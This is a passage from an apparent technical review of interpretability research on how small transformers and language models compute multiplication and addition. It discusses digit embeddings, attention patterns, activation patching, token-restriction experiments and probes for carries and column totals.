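| 72° | 6 | 1 |
| 144° | 2 | 7 |
| 216° | 8 | 3 |
| 288° | 4 | 9 |

Digits that differ by 5 sit directly opposite each other on the two pentagons.

The six terms explain 84% of the variation in the digit embeddings, 95% in the output weights of the last MLP and 99% in the last layer's activations. Six such terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the fit to the embeddings is good but not overwhelming. Part of the 99% may come from the method, because the researchers first compared the activations with the embeddings, which already have this pattern. Adding the two remaining periods made the fit perfect, but ten such terms can fit any ten values.

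The same plot for the answer-only model shows no clear pattern. Both plots come from the position where the models predict c_2, which the answer-only model eventually learns, so the prism can't be necessary for getting a digit right. It may reflect how the ICoT model was trained, or it may help only with the harder columns.

### Where the multiplication happens

Bai and colleagues write that the attention heads realize digit products as Minkowski sums. This claim is too strong, because a weighted sum of two digit codes isn't yet their product.

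No direction in the output of such a head can hold the product, however the network encodes the digits, because of the same parallelogram constraint that explains the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Along any direction, the values for 1×1 and 2×2 must have the same sum as the values for 1×2 and 2×1, but 1 + 4 is 5 and 2 + 2 is 4.

Different pairs of digits can produce the same sum. With equal attention to both digits, the points on the prism for 1 and 2 have the same sum as those for 6 and 7, though the products are 2 and 42. Unequal attention would separate the two pairs, as would the terms with period 10. The network still needs a nonlinear step to turn the combination into a product.

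In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a similar two-stage process in small networks that add numbers modulo 59. Some of these networks average the circular codes of the two numbers and then apply something like an absolute value, which an MLP can easily compute. When the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their codes nearly cancel, and these networks make more mistakes.

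In the multiplication model, the nonlinear step could happen in three places:

- The first layer's MLP could turn the combined digits into a product before anything is fetched. It works on the vector at each position right after attention has brought in the pair.
- Attention could multiply. A head's attention shares can depend on one digit while the vector it copies depends on another, and the head multiplies the two. Zhong and colleagues describe this possibility for addition.
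- The last MLP could do the multiplication after the second layer has gathered all the digits.

The probe for t_k counts against the last option, because it reads the column total before the last MLP. The first option fits best. If earlier positions already hold the products, the second layer only has to add them, which attention does naturally, and the last MLP then finds the digit. But the published attention patterns are averages over 1,000 problems, so they would hide any attention shares that vary with the digits. Bai and colleagues did not analyse the first layer's MLP, so where the multiplication happens remains an inference.

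The model may store the sum of two digit products rather than each product. Position b_2 holds two pairs, a_1 with b_1 and a_0 with b_2, which both belong to column 2. The model never needs these products separately, so it could store only their sum, which is 10 + 3 = 13 in the example. The same applies to the two pairs at c_0, which both belong to column 1.

A network could also multiply by moving around a circle if it placed the numbers in a different order. Modulo 11, doubling repeatedly gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and then 1 again. On a circle in this order, multiplying by 2 moves one step and multiplying by 4 moves two. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied one-layer transformers that multiply modulo 165 and other numbers. They sorted the numbers in this kind of order within suitable groups and found that a few frequencies accounted for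 over 94% of the variation in most groups of embeddings.

The digits on the prism, by contrast, are arranged by ordinary remainders. This suits addition because it helps with finding the last digit of a column total, but it doesn't explain how the model gets 42 from 7 and 6.

### The order in which the digits are learned

Bai and colleagues also recorded the loss for each answer digit during training. The answer-only model quickly learned c_0, c_1 and c_7, and later c_2. It never learned c_3 to c_6, even though these digits then accounted for almost all of the remaining loss and were the only ones still receiving training signal. The 12-layer model got stuck in the same way. The researchers conclude that both models lacked the links between distant digits and had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss.

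c_7 is among the easy digits even though all sixteen digit products affect it. When predicting it, the model can also use the answer digits it has already written, which are always correct in training.

To write c_k, the model needs the carry from column k−1. That column's total ends in c_(k−1), which is already in the text, so a close estimate of the total is enough. The column sums s_(k−1) and s_(k−2) give that estimate, because the columns further to the right can add at most 4 to the total. For c_7 in 4721×8356, the sums in columns 6 and 5 are 32 and 68, so the total t_6 is between 38 and 42. Since c_6 is 9, t_6 must be 39, and its carry of 3 is c_7.

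Counting only the digit products that the model then needs gives a different picture of how hard each digit is:

| Answer digit | Products that affect it | Products needed if the previous digit is known | Answer-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_0 | 1 | 1 | learned early |
| c_1 | 3 | 3 | learned early |
| c_2 | 6 | 5 | learned later |
| c_3 | 10 | 9 | never learned |
| c_4 | 13 | 10 | never learned |
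| c_5 | 15 | 9 | never learned |
| c_6 | 16 | 6 | never learned |
| c_7 | 16 | 3 | learned early |

The four digits the model learned are the four that need the fewest products by this count. This count explains the position of c_7 better than the full count does, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the previous digit in this way. It also means the dependencies are somewhat shorter than Bai and colleagues suggest.

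The models in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) write the highest digit first, and there too the outer digits come first and the middle ones last. Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that long-range dependency comes from how the digits are laid out and processed, not from multiplication itself.

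The learning curves are hard to reconcile with the 81% digit accuracy. If the answer-only model always got its four learned digits right, it would have to get the other four right about 62% of the time to reach 81%, which is a high rate for digits it never learned. If those successes were independent, it would also solve about 15% of whole products, but it solves only 1%. The digit count may include symbols that are always right, such as the separators before the answer.

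### Training attention to predict the column total

If the answer-only model fails because it never learns to gather the right products, an extra training signal for the column totals should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to two of the four heads in the second layer. At the position where the model predicts c_k, each readout computes

z_k = w·(output of the head)

and training penalizes the squared difference between z_k and the true column total t_k, averaged over both heads and all eight digits. The full loss is

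L = L_answer + λ·L_totals

where L_answer is the ordinary loss for predicting the text and λ sets the weight of the new part. The readouts are a side branch, so the model doesn't receive z_k as an input when it writes the digit.

With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It again learned c_0, c_1 and c_7 first, then c_2, c_3, c_4 and c_6, and finally c_5.

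The new loss also encourages the model to multiply digits in the first layer and store the products. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. If the attention weights don't depend on the digits' values, a linear readout of that output can produce t_k only if the first layer has already computed the products.

It also needs no separate step for the carry, at least to get close to t_k. The head could add the lower columns with smaller weights:

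s_2 + s_1/10 + s_0/100 = 55 + 1.7 + 0.06 = 56.76

The whole part is the column total, 56. This is the same graded carry that Wen and colleagues propose for addition, and the last MLP would only have to turn it into the digit 6. Bai and colleagues don't report whether either of their successful models works like this.

The experiment shows that two layers are enough and that supervising t_k is one way to make training succeed. It is weaker evidence about why answer-only training fails, because the loss gives the model the correct intermediate result for every column, and that much help might overcome several different obstacles. This supervision also works only for tasks where the researchers already know which intermediate results the model needs. They acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication.

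### Two successful models compared

The model with the extra loss developed attention patterns much like those of the ICoT model. Its first-layer heads also attend to pairs of digits, and its second layer gathers the pairs needed for each answer digit. The similarity, despite such different training, suggests that an attention tree is a natural way for a two-layer transformer to multiply.

The models aren't identical, however. In the model with the extra loss, one second-layer head attends to all the relevant input digits at once. When the model writes c_2, for example, this head attends to a_0, a_1, a_2, b_0, b_1 and b_2. Bai and colleagues say only that the two mechanisms are similar.

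It isn't clear what the extra head contributes. Without the stored pairs, it would gather only a weighted sum of digits, which can't provide the products. But first-layer heads can also store information at the input digits, so the vector at b_2 may contain more than the digit b_2. The extra head could be reading products there or supplying a rough estimate of the total.

### Attention patterns as evidence of use

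Bai and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They studied only one problem size and the smallest architecture that succeeded. In a model with more layers, later layers could use totals that earlier ones had formed, so the model would not have to rebuild every carry from digit products.

The bigger gap is in the causal evidence. The researchers changed input digits and the training loss but didn't overwrite or remove any stored vectors. A head can attend to a position without passing on anything that affects the answer. The perfect score and the match between the fetched pairs and the required products make the proposed mechanism likely but don't test each step of it.

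Satariyan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a six-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication from answers alone, with spaces between the digits. They paired problems that nearly always had the same sum in column 3, but one received a carry of 10 and the other a carry of 5. They then copied the vector at the space just before c_3 from the problem with the carry of 5 into the other. Copying it after the fifth layer changed c_3 to the digit for the smaller carry in 84% of cases.

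So that model uses a vector that contains the carry or the column total. The test can't distinguish the two because the column sums match. It also doesn't show whether digit products such as those at b_0 and b_2 in the two-layer model affect the answer in the same way.

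## Whether depth, training signal or digit layout keeps models from learning to multiply

Researchers give three explanations for why training on answers alone usually fails to teach a transformer to multiply. The network may have too few layers for all the steps. It may have enough layers, but the loss on the answer digits may not lead training to the right weights. Or the layout of the digits may require too much computation at a single position. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so researchers can test them by changing the number of layers, the training data or the text format.

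### More layers

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two five-digit numbers. They began with a single layer and fixed some digits of the second factor at zero. In 57257×00002 = 114514, for example, the whole calculation is one row of long multiplication, but if the second factor has several free digits, the model has to add rows. With d for a free digit and the highest answer digit first, the results were:

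| Second factor | Columns where rows overlap | Digits right there | Digits right elsewhere | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000d | none | – | 94–100% | 85.3% |
| d000d | 4 and 5 | 29–40% | 85–100% | 16.8% |
| 000dd | 1 to 5 | 20–45% | 94–100% | 5.2% |
| ddddd | 1 to 8 | 10–40% | 91–100% | 0% |

The models did well in columns that receive digits from only one row and poorly in columns where rows overlap. On the middle digits of full products, they did no better than chance.

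That is expected of a single layer, because attention can bring the digits together only once, and the one MLP that follows would have to multiply every pair, add the products and handle the carry. The two-layer model that Bai and colleagues studied can store digit products at earlier positions and add them in its second layer.

A one-layer model has difficulty multiplying even by one digit when carries form a chain, as in 47134×9 = 424206. With three attention heads, it attends to only three neighbouring digits at a time. It got 89.8% of such products right when it wrote the highest digit first and 99.3% when it wrote the lowest first, because it could then infer the carry from the digits it had already written.

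For two five-digit factors, more layers helped, but not by themselves. Deeper models got 1.6% of products right, or 8.7% when they wrote the lowest digit first. Qiu and colleagues then added easier training examples, in which the second factor has only one free digit, and the two figures rose to 64.9% and 99.9%. In a one-layer model, neither the easier examples nor the reversed digits helped at all. The results by depth, which seem to include the easier examples, also show how much digit order matters:

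| Layers | Highest digit first | Lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

Depth was necessary in these experiments, but most of the gain came from training deep models on better examples. Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained only on full products did badly even when the second factor had one free digit, which suggests that it had never learned basic multiplication. Including too many or too few easy examples lowered accuracy.

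The easier examples are partial products posed as separate problems. When Deng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on partial products alone, accuracy on full multiplication fell. Qiu and colleagues instead mixed partial products with full multiplication problems, and training on both together can reward a model for using partial products to compute the full product.

The 99.9% result needs replication because the training was very short. Qiu and colleagues report 2,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 128,000 examples. Satariyan and colleagues used 100 times as many, counting repeats, to reach 89% on shorter numbers.

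A follow-up by much the same team does not provide that replication. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, compare deeper networks, reversed digits and written steps to ways people learn arithmetic. Many of the numbers are identical to those from 2024, although the stated length of training is now 5,000 steps. The new study reports 79.1% for depth alone and 99.9% for depth plus reversed digits. The earlier study reported 1.6% and 8.7% for the same setups, and reached the higher figures only with easier examples. The 2026 figures probably also depend on those examples but are reported without mentioning them, which would make depth look far more effective than it was.

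In the follow-up, a one-layer model that wrote out the rows of long multiplication got 80.2% of five-digit products right, and 99.6% with the lowest digit first. Written steps can therefore substitute for layers, since each new token gives the model another pass. The follow-up also tested division, where the school method starts from the highest digit. Reversing the answer in division lowered a deeper model's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%. Reversal helps multiplication because carries move from lower digits to higher ones, so it doesn't help with all arithmetic.

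### What a shallow network could compute

A network that fails at a task after training may still be able to do it with weights that training didn't find. Researchers can set the weights by hand to find out what a network can compute.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, did this for the product of a long number and a two-digit number. Their method gives digits that belong together, such as the units of both factors and of the answer, the same position code. They prove that a two-layer transformer with ten attention heads in total can then multiply correctly as long as the first factor has at most

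2^⌊(d−34)/6⌋ − 3

digits, where d is the length of the vector at each position. With 256 numbers per vector, this allows more than 137 billion digits.

Cho and colleagues also trained such models on first factors of up to 40 digits. One-layer models failed even on lengths they had seen in training, while models with two or more layers learned the task and could handle numbers longer than those in training. Cho and colleagues therefore believe that two layers are the minimum, which is plausible, although a failed training run can't prove that one layer is too few.

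The construction doesn't cover 4721×8306, because it handles only a two-digit factor, which puts at most two digit products in any column, while a four-digit factor puts up to four. The best evidence for four-digit factors is the two-layer network of Bai and colleagues, which learned to multiply them when it was trained with written steps that were deleted during training or with an extra loss on the column totals. So a lack of layers can't explain why answer-only training fails on four-digit factors written lowest digit first.

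In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with ordinary position codes that learns multiplication from four-digit numbers should, in theory, ignore any further digits in longer ones. It would answer 14721×8306 as if it were 4721×8306. They attribute this to the training data and the position codes, and cite a theorem that transformers can approximate any continuous function. But that theorem puts no limit on the number of layers, so it is weak evidence about what six or twelve layers can do.

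### Whether the loss rewards partial progress

Bai and colleagues argue that training with the ordinary loss settles on a solution that misses the middle digits, and that adding a loss on column totals gets training past it. They don't explain in detail why the added loss works so much better, but a simple count gives a likely reason.

If a model has every part of a column total except one digit product, its best prediction of the answer digit is right 27% of the time, because the product of two random digits ends in 0 that often. With two products missing, the best prediction is right 14.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 10% expected from random guessing. A model that has learned half of the products in a middle column is therefore almost no better at predicting the answer digit. The extra loss instead measures the distance from the column total itself, so it falls with every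 product the model learns.

Qiu and colleagues' easier examples could help for the same reason. In 57257×00002, each column contains only one product of two digits, so the model benefits as soon as it learns that product. Written steps break the task down in a similar way. Satariyan and colleagues' model reached 100% in 13,000 training steps when it could write its working. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) also reports that GPT-2 networks trained from scratch on 808,000 products learned quickly when every example contained the steps.

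Answer-only training doesn't always get stuck at 1%. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023), Yang, Ding and colleagues trained MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters and 40 layers, on 50 million arithmetic expressions. Expressions with several operations came with written steps, but a single product such as 1234×7809 = 9,636,306 came with only the answer. Training started with numbers of up to five digits and later added 50,000 expressions with numbers of up to 12 digits.

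Bai and colleagues cite this model as evidence that size doesn't solve the problem, since its accuracy levelled off at 95%. They describe it as fine-tuned, although Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Math is hard*, quotes a lower figure from the study, 85.16% for five-digit products, and notes that accuracy keeps falling as the numbers get longer. Both figures could be correct if the 95% refers to four-digit products.

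Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, concludes that the model never learned an algorithm for multiplication. But accuracy would also fall if the model used a sound method with a small chance of error at each digit, so we can't tell from the figures whether he is right. MathGLM did learn to produce the middle digits from training on answers alone, because a model unable to produce them could not get 85% of products right.

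MathGLM had many layers, a very large training set and many short products to start from, and it isn't clear which advantage made this possible. A version with 500 million parameters scored 83.45% on five-digit products, but it also has 40 layers, so the comparison tests the network's width, not its depth.

### A space between the digits

Satariyan and colleagues tested the text format. They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters, not counting the token codes, on a million four-digit products with the highest digit first. In one version, a space separates the digits:

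4 7 2 1 * 8 3 0 6 = 3 9 2 1 2 6 2 6

Three runs with different random seeds got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right. A single run without spaces reached 1%.

The models with spaces learned columns 3 and 4 last. Without spaces, the error on the middle digits stayed high for 200,000 training steps, twice as long as the runs with spaces took.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space before each answer digit gives the model a position used only to predict that digit. A transformer predicts each token at the position before it. Without spaces, the model predicts c_3 at the position of the answer digit c_4, so it must use one vector both to represent c_4 and to compute c_3. With spaces, it predicts c_3 at the space after c_4, which they call the prediction slot of column 3.

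The model's learned token embeddings fit this idea. The ten digits lie on a circle in order of value, and the space lies at the centre, so it favours no digit. The network also uses the same embeddings to read and write tokens, which may matter. Without spaces, the vector that should predict c_3 starts out as the embedding of c_4, which pushes the model towards repeating that digit. Training can cancel this push, but the model then has more to learn.

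### The carry as an angle

Besides separating digits, the prediction slot for column 3 also represents the incoming carry. After the fourth layer, the vectors at this slot form a ring ordered by the carry, which Satariyan and colleagues compare to a dial. Products in which no column receives a carry, such as 1021×1022, fill only a short arc, while products in which all seven columns that can receive a carry do so, such as 5176×9739, nearly close the ring. After the last layer, the vectors are grouped by answer digit instead of ordered by carry.

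The ring seems to separate more carry values than the model needs. Carries of 5 and 15 lead to the same answer digit, and the model has already written the higher columns, so it could treat the two alike. The exact layout is uncertain because the maps come from one seed per figure and the mapping methods can distort the data's shape.

The patching test on column 3, which replaces a carry of 10 with a carry of 5, shows that the model uses these vectors. If the column sum is 40, for example, the answer digit should change from 0 to 5. Copying the slot's vector had more effect in later layers:

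| Copied after layer | Column-3 digit follows the copied vector |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | at most 11%, at any position |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |

Copying the vector after the sixth and last layer is uninformative, because that vector alone determines the output. From the third layer on, copying vectors at any other position had almost no effect.

Varying the difference between the two carries shifted the digit in column 3 by the expected amount in 95 to 100% of cases. This is higher than the 84% in the first test, perhaps because the second test starts from the digit the model gave, even if that digit was wrong. The result also held for columns 1, 2 and 7, but only partly for columns 4 to 6.

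Column 4 shows why. Copying the vector at column 4's own slot had no effect through the fourth layer, but copying the one at column 5's slot after the third or fourth layer changed the column-4 digit in 36 to 39% of cases. The model writes column 5 first, and it needs the carry into column 4 to get the column-5 digit right. It seems to work out that carry at column 5's slot and then pass it to column 4's.

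This account is reasonable, but the evidence is much weaker than for column 3. After the fifth layer, copying at column 4's own slot worked in only 15% of cases, so most of the information must also reach the digit some other way. Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the attention heads that would pass the carry along.

The remaining mistakes are mostly in columns 3 and 4, and the digit is almost always off by one. A carry that is off by one would cause this, and so would a small error on the circle of digits, where neighbours differ by one. One could distinguish these causes by checking whether the mistakes cluster where the carry is close to changing, as Wen and colleagues found for addition.

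### Room to compute or a free position

Spaces also add positions, so they might help simply by giving the network more room to compute. Satariyan and colleagues cite earlier work on this effect. Goyal and colleagues trained models with special pause tokens in 2023. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that a model can use filler tokens, such as repeated dots, for hidden computation. London and Kanade argued in 2025 that pause tokens increase what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can express.

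Extra positions let the network do more work in parallel, which suits multiplication, but they do not add layers, because every position passes through the same six. Gains from extra tokens also don't always mean the model stores intermediate results in them. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler tokens could improve multiplication even when their positions had no access to the problem.

The patching results show that the slots hold information about the carry. This fits the idea of a free position but doesn't rule out the other explanation, because a model would need this information wherever it predicts the digit. Testing the failed model without spaces for any trace of the ring would help, but Satariyan and colleagues did not report such a test.

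Neither extra room nor a free position is strictly necessary. Bai and colleagues' two-layer model multiplies four-digit numbers without spaces between the digits, though it has the easier task of writing the lowest digit first. Spaces therefore seem only to make a solution easier to find.

### Comparing the experiments

The studies differ in so many ways that their accuracies can't be compared directly:

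| | Bai and colleagues | Satariyan and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues (2024) | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits per factor | 4 | 4 | 5 | up to 12 |
| Layers | 2 or 12 | 6 | 1 to 12 | 40 |
| First answer digit | lowest | highest | either | highest |
| Training examples | 80,800 | 1 million | 128,000 | 50 million, mixed operations |
| Extra easy products | none reported | probably | in some models | yes |
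| Products right without written steps | about 1% | 78–89% with spaces, 1% without | 0–99.9% | 85% for five digits |

The entry on easy products for Satariyan and colleagues needs an explanation. They write that products with many carries are rare among random factors, and that they chose their training examples so that every number of carries was well represented. But a rough calculation suggests that products with many carries are common. If both factors are random numbers from 0 to 9999, about a third of products have a carry into all seven columns that can receive one, while products without any carry are rare. Their selection would then have added easy products, as Qiu and colleagues did on purpose. If the 2,000 test problems have the same mix, the 89% is also higher than it would be on random factors.

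This doesn't explain the difference between their own two formats, assuming that both used the same examples. That comparison is the clearest evidence that layout matters, but the format without spaces was trained only once. That run could have failed by chance even if such training succeeds half the time. Bai and colleagues also report failures without spaces, which makes bad luck less likely, though they used other networks and far fewer examples.

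The experiments suggest that models fail to multiply more because they don't learn how than because they lack the capacity, at least for four-digit factors. Changing the training can make the same two-layer network succeed instead of fail, and changing the text format can do this for the same six-layer network. Depth matters more when the model writes the highest digit first, because it then has to work out each carry without the lower answer digits.

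Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the answer or only in the factors. If spaces in the answer are enough, the free position is probably what helps. If spaces in the factors work as well, extra room is the better explanation. They also suggest trying a different filler token and running several seeds of each format with the same compute.

Training a six-layer model without spaces, but with the extra loss on column totals, could separate the effect of layout from that of training signal. If the model learns to multiply, the free positions aren't necessary, and spaces only help ordinary training find a solution. If it still fails, the layout itself is an obstacle. A two-layer model with spaces would test depth in the same way. Training the model of Bai and colleagues on a million products would show how much of its failure comes from having only 80,800.

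## At which tokens intermediate results sit, and whether the model uses them

The small multiplication networks and general language models seem to keep intermediate results at different tokens. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues gathers pairs of digits at earlier tokens and retrieves them when it writes the answer. In general language models, most evidence suggests that intermediate results sit at the last token of the prompt, usually the "=" sign, where the network predicts the answer. In both cases, finding a quantity at a token doesn't show that the network uses it there.

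### How the numbers reach the last token

The evidence for the last token goes back to models that are now old. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced numbers through GPT-J and three other models. They used causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching that measures how much each component contributes to a change in the output. They asked a question such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at one token with its output for a question with other numbers. If r′ is the original answer and r is the answer to the other question, the effect of the swap is

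½ · [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

where P is the model's probability for an answer before the swap and P\* is the probability after it. The effect is large when the swap moves probability from the original answer to the other one.

In GPT-J, the first layer's MLP had a large effect at the number tokens. At the last token, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. These effects would make sense if attention brings the numbers to the last token and the late MLPs add them, but those MLPs might only pass the numbers on.

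To find out, the researchers repeated the swaps with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Swapping a component that holds the numbers should still have an effect, but swapping one that holds the result, 32, should not. The late MLPs' share of the effect of all MLPs, measured at the last token, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The attention layers with the largest effect stayed much the same. The other three models gave similar results.

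This control also provides evidence about carries. Both 25+7 and 21+11 make 32, but only the first needs a carry. If the late MLPs produced a carry that later layers still had to add, swapping their outputs between such problems should change the answer. The swap has little effect, which suggests that the late MLPs produce something close to the finished result.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model from 2022. They applied the model's final output step to the last token's vector after every attention and MLP sublayer to see which token it would produce at that point. It would produce one of the input numbers after some attention sublayers, but never after an MLP. For sums up to 99, the right answer ranked first from about layer 32 to 34 onwards. For larger sums, it clearly ranked first only in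 the last layer.

They also swapped the attention output of single layers between questions that differ in one number or in the operator, such as 78+62 with 78+93 or 78−62. The swaps suggest that layers 12 to 19 bring in the numbers and the operator. Swapping the operator information in layer 14 alone lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. The plus sign did not reliably appear as the top token until layer 37, so information can affect the answer long before it shows up as the top token.

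That weakens another of their conclusions. In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers ever appeared as the top token, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats this number as the argument of a function that transforms the other. A simpler explanation is that both numbers are present and the method misses one, for example because the network stores it as angles. The researchers also acknowledge they haven't shown that the MLPs rely on the information attention brings in.

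### Making the earlier tokens wait

Swapping one component at a time can't rule out useful computation at earlier tokens. In 42+20+15, for example, the network could compute 62 at the token "20" and copy it to the last token. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) tested whether models need such stored results by preventing them from being computed at earlier tokens.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and gives each number in these problems one token. They restricted the network in three stages:

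1. For the first 15 layers, every token waits. The researchers replace the vector at "20" with its average over many prompts that have 20 in the same place but other numbers around it. The average still encodes 20 and its place in a sum, but nothing about 42.
2. In the next two layers, the last token can attend to all the others. The other tokens can attend only to themselves and to the marker that starts the text.
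3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token too can attend only to itself and the start marker.

The restricted network still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solves, so it doesn't need to compute 42+20 at an earlier token. In the full model, cutting the last token's attention to the other tokens in the first of the two middle layers sharply reduced accuracy on every task, and cutting it in the second affected all but two tasks. Removing 59 of the 64 attention heads in these layers still left 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums. Three of the important heads each attend to a different one of the three numbers.

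The result shows that the model can do without intermediate results at earlier tokens, but the full model may still store some there. The last token could also form intermediate results of its own by adding 42 and 20 in one layer and 15 in a later one, just as Claude Opus 4.5 seems to form 21, 42 and 49 at increasing depths of a single token.

The restricted network failed on word problems and Python code, solving at most 2% of the additions and subtractions that the full model solves. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these formats need extra components for understanding language or code. But the averages keep the words and change only the numbers, so much of that understanding should remain. The network may instead fail because the numbers reach the last token through other tokens, for example from "20" to the variable name "b". This would fit the finding of Naganna and colleagues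 that the same late neurons help with addition in symbols, code and words.

### Why small multipliers might use earlier tokens

The two-layer multiplier and the six-layer one of Satariyan and colleagues differ from Llama in task, tokenization, training and depth, so several explanations are possible.

If the task were the reason, restricting a language model in the same way should harm multiplication more than addition. The results are mixed. This is the share of the problems solved by the full model that the restricted one also solved:

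| Model | Two-number addition | Two-number multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-J | 64.7% | 79.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.0% | 78.0% |

GPT-J and Pythia solve few products to begin with, and these may be the easy ones. In the Llama models, the loss could mean that some multiplication happens at earlier tokens or that the last token needs to attend to the numbers in more layers. Answers stay below 1,000, so these tests provide little evidence about long products.

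The effect of tokenization is harder to judge. The small multiplication models can combine digits at four positions in a four-digit factor, while each number in these Llama tests takes up only one position. Mamidanna and colleagues left out models such as Qwen and Gemma because their method can't yet handle numbers that take up several tokens. No comparable test shows whether those models store results at the input digits.

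Their own explanation is that a language model is trained at every token to predict the next one, which might leave it no capacity for preparing later results. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small multipliers also learn by predicting the next token. Attention links the positions, so an error in a later answer digit during training also changes what the network learns to store at earlier tokens.

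How often a stored result is useful may matter more. A network trained only on multiplication needs the digit products for every problem, but in ordinary text, the tokens up to "20" don't determine whether a sum will be needed, and the model also has other things to predict.

The number of layers probably matters too. In Llama 3 8B, 15 layers remain after the numbers have reached the last token, which is enough for several steps at one position. A two-layer network can hardly gather the digits, multiply them and add the products at one position, so storing the products at earlier tokens saves it a layer.

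The averaging method could also test whether the two-layer multiplier depends on its stored products. Researchers could replace the first-layer vector at b_2 with its average over problems with the same b_2. The vector would still encode b_2, but not the products of a_1 with b_1 and a_0 with b_2. If the second layer uses those products, the model should get c_2 wrong more often.

### When the probe does the arithmetic

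Researchers usually keep probes simple so that the probes can't do the arithmetic themselves. But even a linear probe can detect a units carry that the network never computed, and in a sum of two numbers the same is true of every other carry. The carry into column k is 1 exactly when

10^(k−1) · (a_(k−1) + b_(k−1)) + … + 10 · (a_1 + b_1) + (a_0 + b_0) ≥ 10^k

For 147+855, the carry into the hundreds is 1 because 47+55 is at least 100. The sum 47+55 is a weighted sum of digits, which is what a linear probe computes. So if a vector encodes every digit along its own direction, a linear probe can find any carry, even at the end of a long chain of nines. The probe needs precise weights, and an imprecise one would make mistakes near the threshold, where a model with a noisy carry also makes them.

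Comparison with a failing model is a stronger control. Both two-layer models that Bai and colleagues compared receive the same digits, but the probe for the column total works much better on the one that can multiply. The successful model has therefore done something useful that the other hasn't, which could be the multiplication itself or, in part, bringing the right digits to that position.

A network with random weights provides another baseline. Its attention also mixes information from different tokens, so a probe fitted to it shows how accurate the probe can be when the network has learned nothing. Only accuracy above that level can count as evidence of something the trained network learned.

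None of these controls shows that the network uses the carry. Showing that requires changing the carry in the network's activations and checking the effect on the answer. This test needs its own control, because a large enough push to the activations in any direction can alter an answer. In the Olmo model, Dalton compared pushes along the carry probe's direction with equally large pushes along three random directions at right angles to it. Over 73 problems, pushes along the carry direction favoured the answer with the changed carry no more than the random pushes did.

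### A right answer inside a model that gets it wrong

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* shows how hard it can be to interpret a successful probe. It tests Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums, half of which the model got wrong. At the "=" sign, the researchers trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were over 90% accurate. A probe that copied the model's answer would give the correct digit only half the time, so the best probes for the correct digit must have been right on at least about 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

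The researchers considered whether the probes might be doing the addition themselves. In layer 5, small neural networks could read each input digit with 88 to 100% accuracy, but probes could not yet find the correct answer. If the digits were enough for a probe to compute the answer, the probes should have found it in that layer too.

This control helps, but it isn't decisive. The probes had only 560 training examples, too few to learn three-digit addition from scratch. Later layers might store the digits in a form that is easier to add, such as the rough size of each number. The researchers cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

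A probe may recover the correct answer even when the model never computed it, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the model works out the right answer and then writes a different one. Suppose the model's estimate is always too low when a carry is due. It estimates 398 for 246+155, when the sum is 401, and correctly estimates 391 for 250+141, so it writes 3 as the first digit of both. A probe trained on correct answers could learn to assign estimates above 396 to the four hundreds and get both first digits right, although the vector for the first sum never contained 401.

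The probes can still help detect mistakes. Comparing the model's answer with the correct answer, both as read by the probes, predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to make a mistake. A similar detector, also trained only on plain sums, correctly flagged 178 mistakes in the written steps of word problems. When the researchers asked the model to redo those steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of them. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found that asking again corrected only 0.08% of wrong digits. The model may still hold the right answer internally, but these low rates show that it can't easily use it.

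A better test would shift the vector in a middle layer along the probe's direction for the correct digit, then check whether later layers correct the answer.

### Carry or column total

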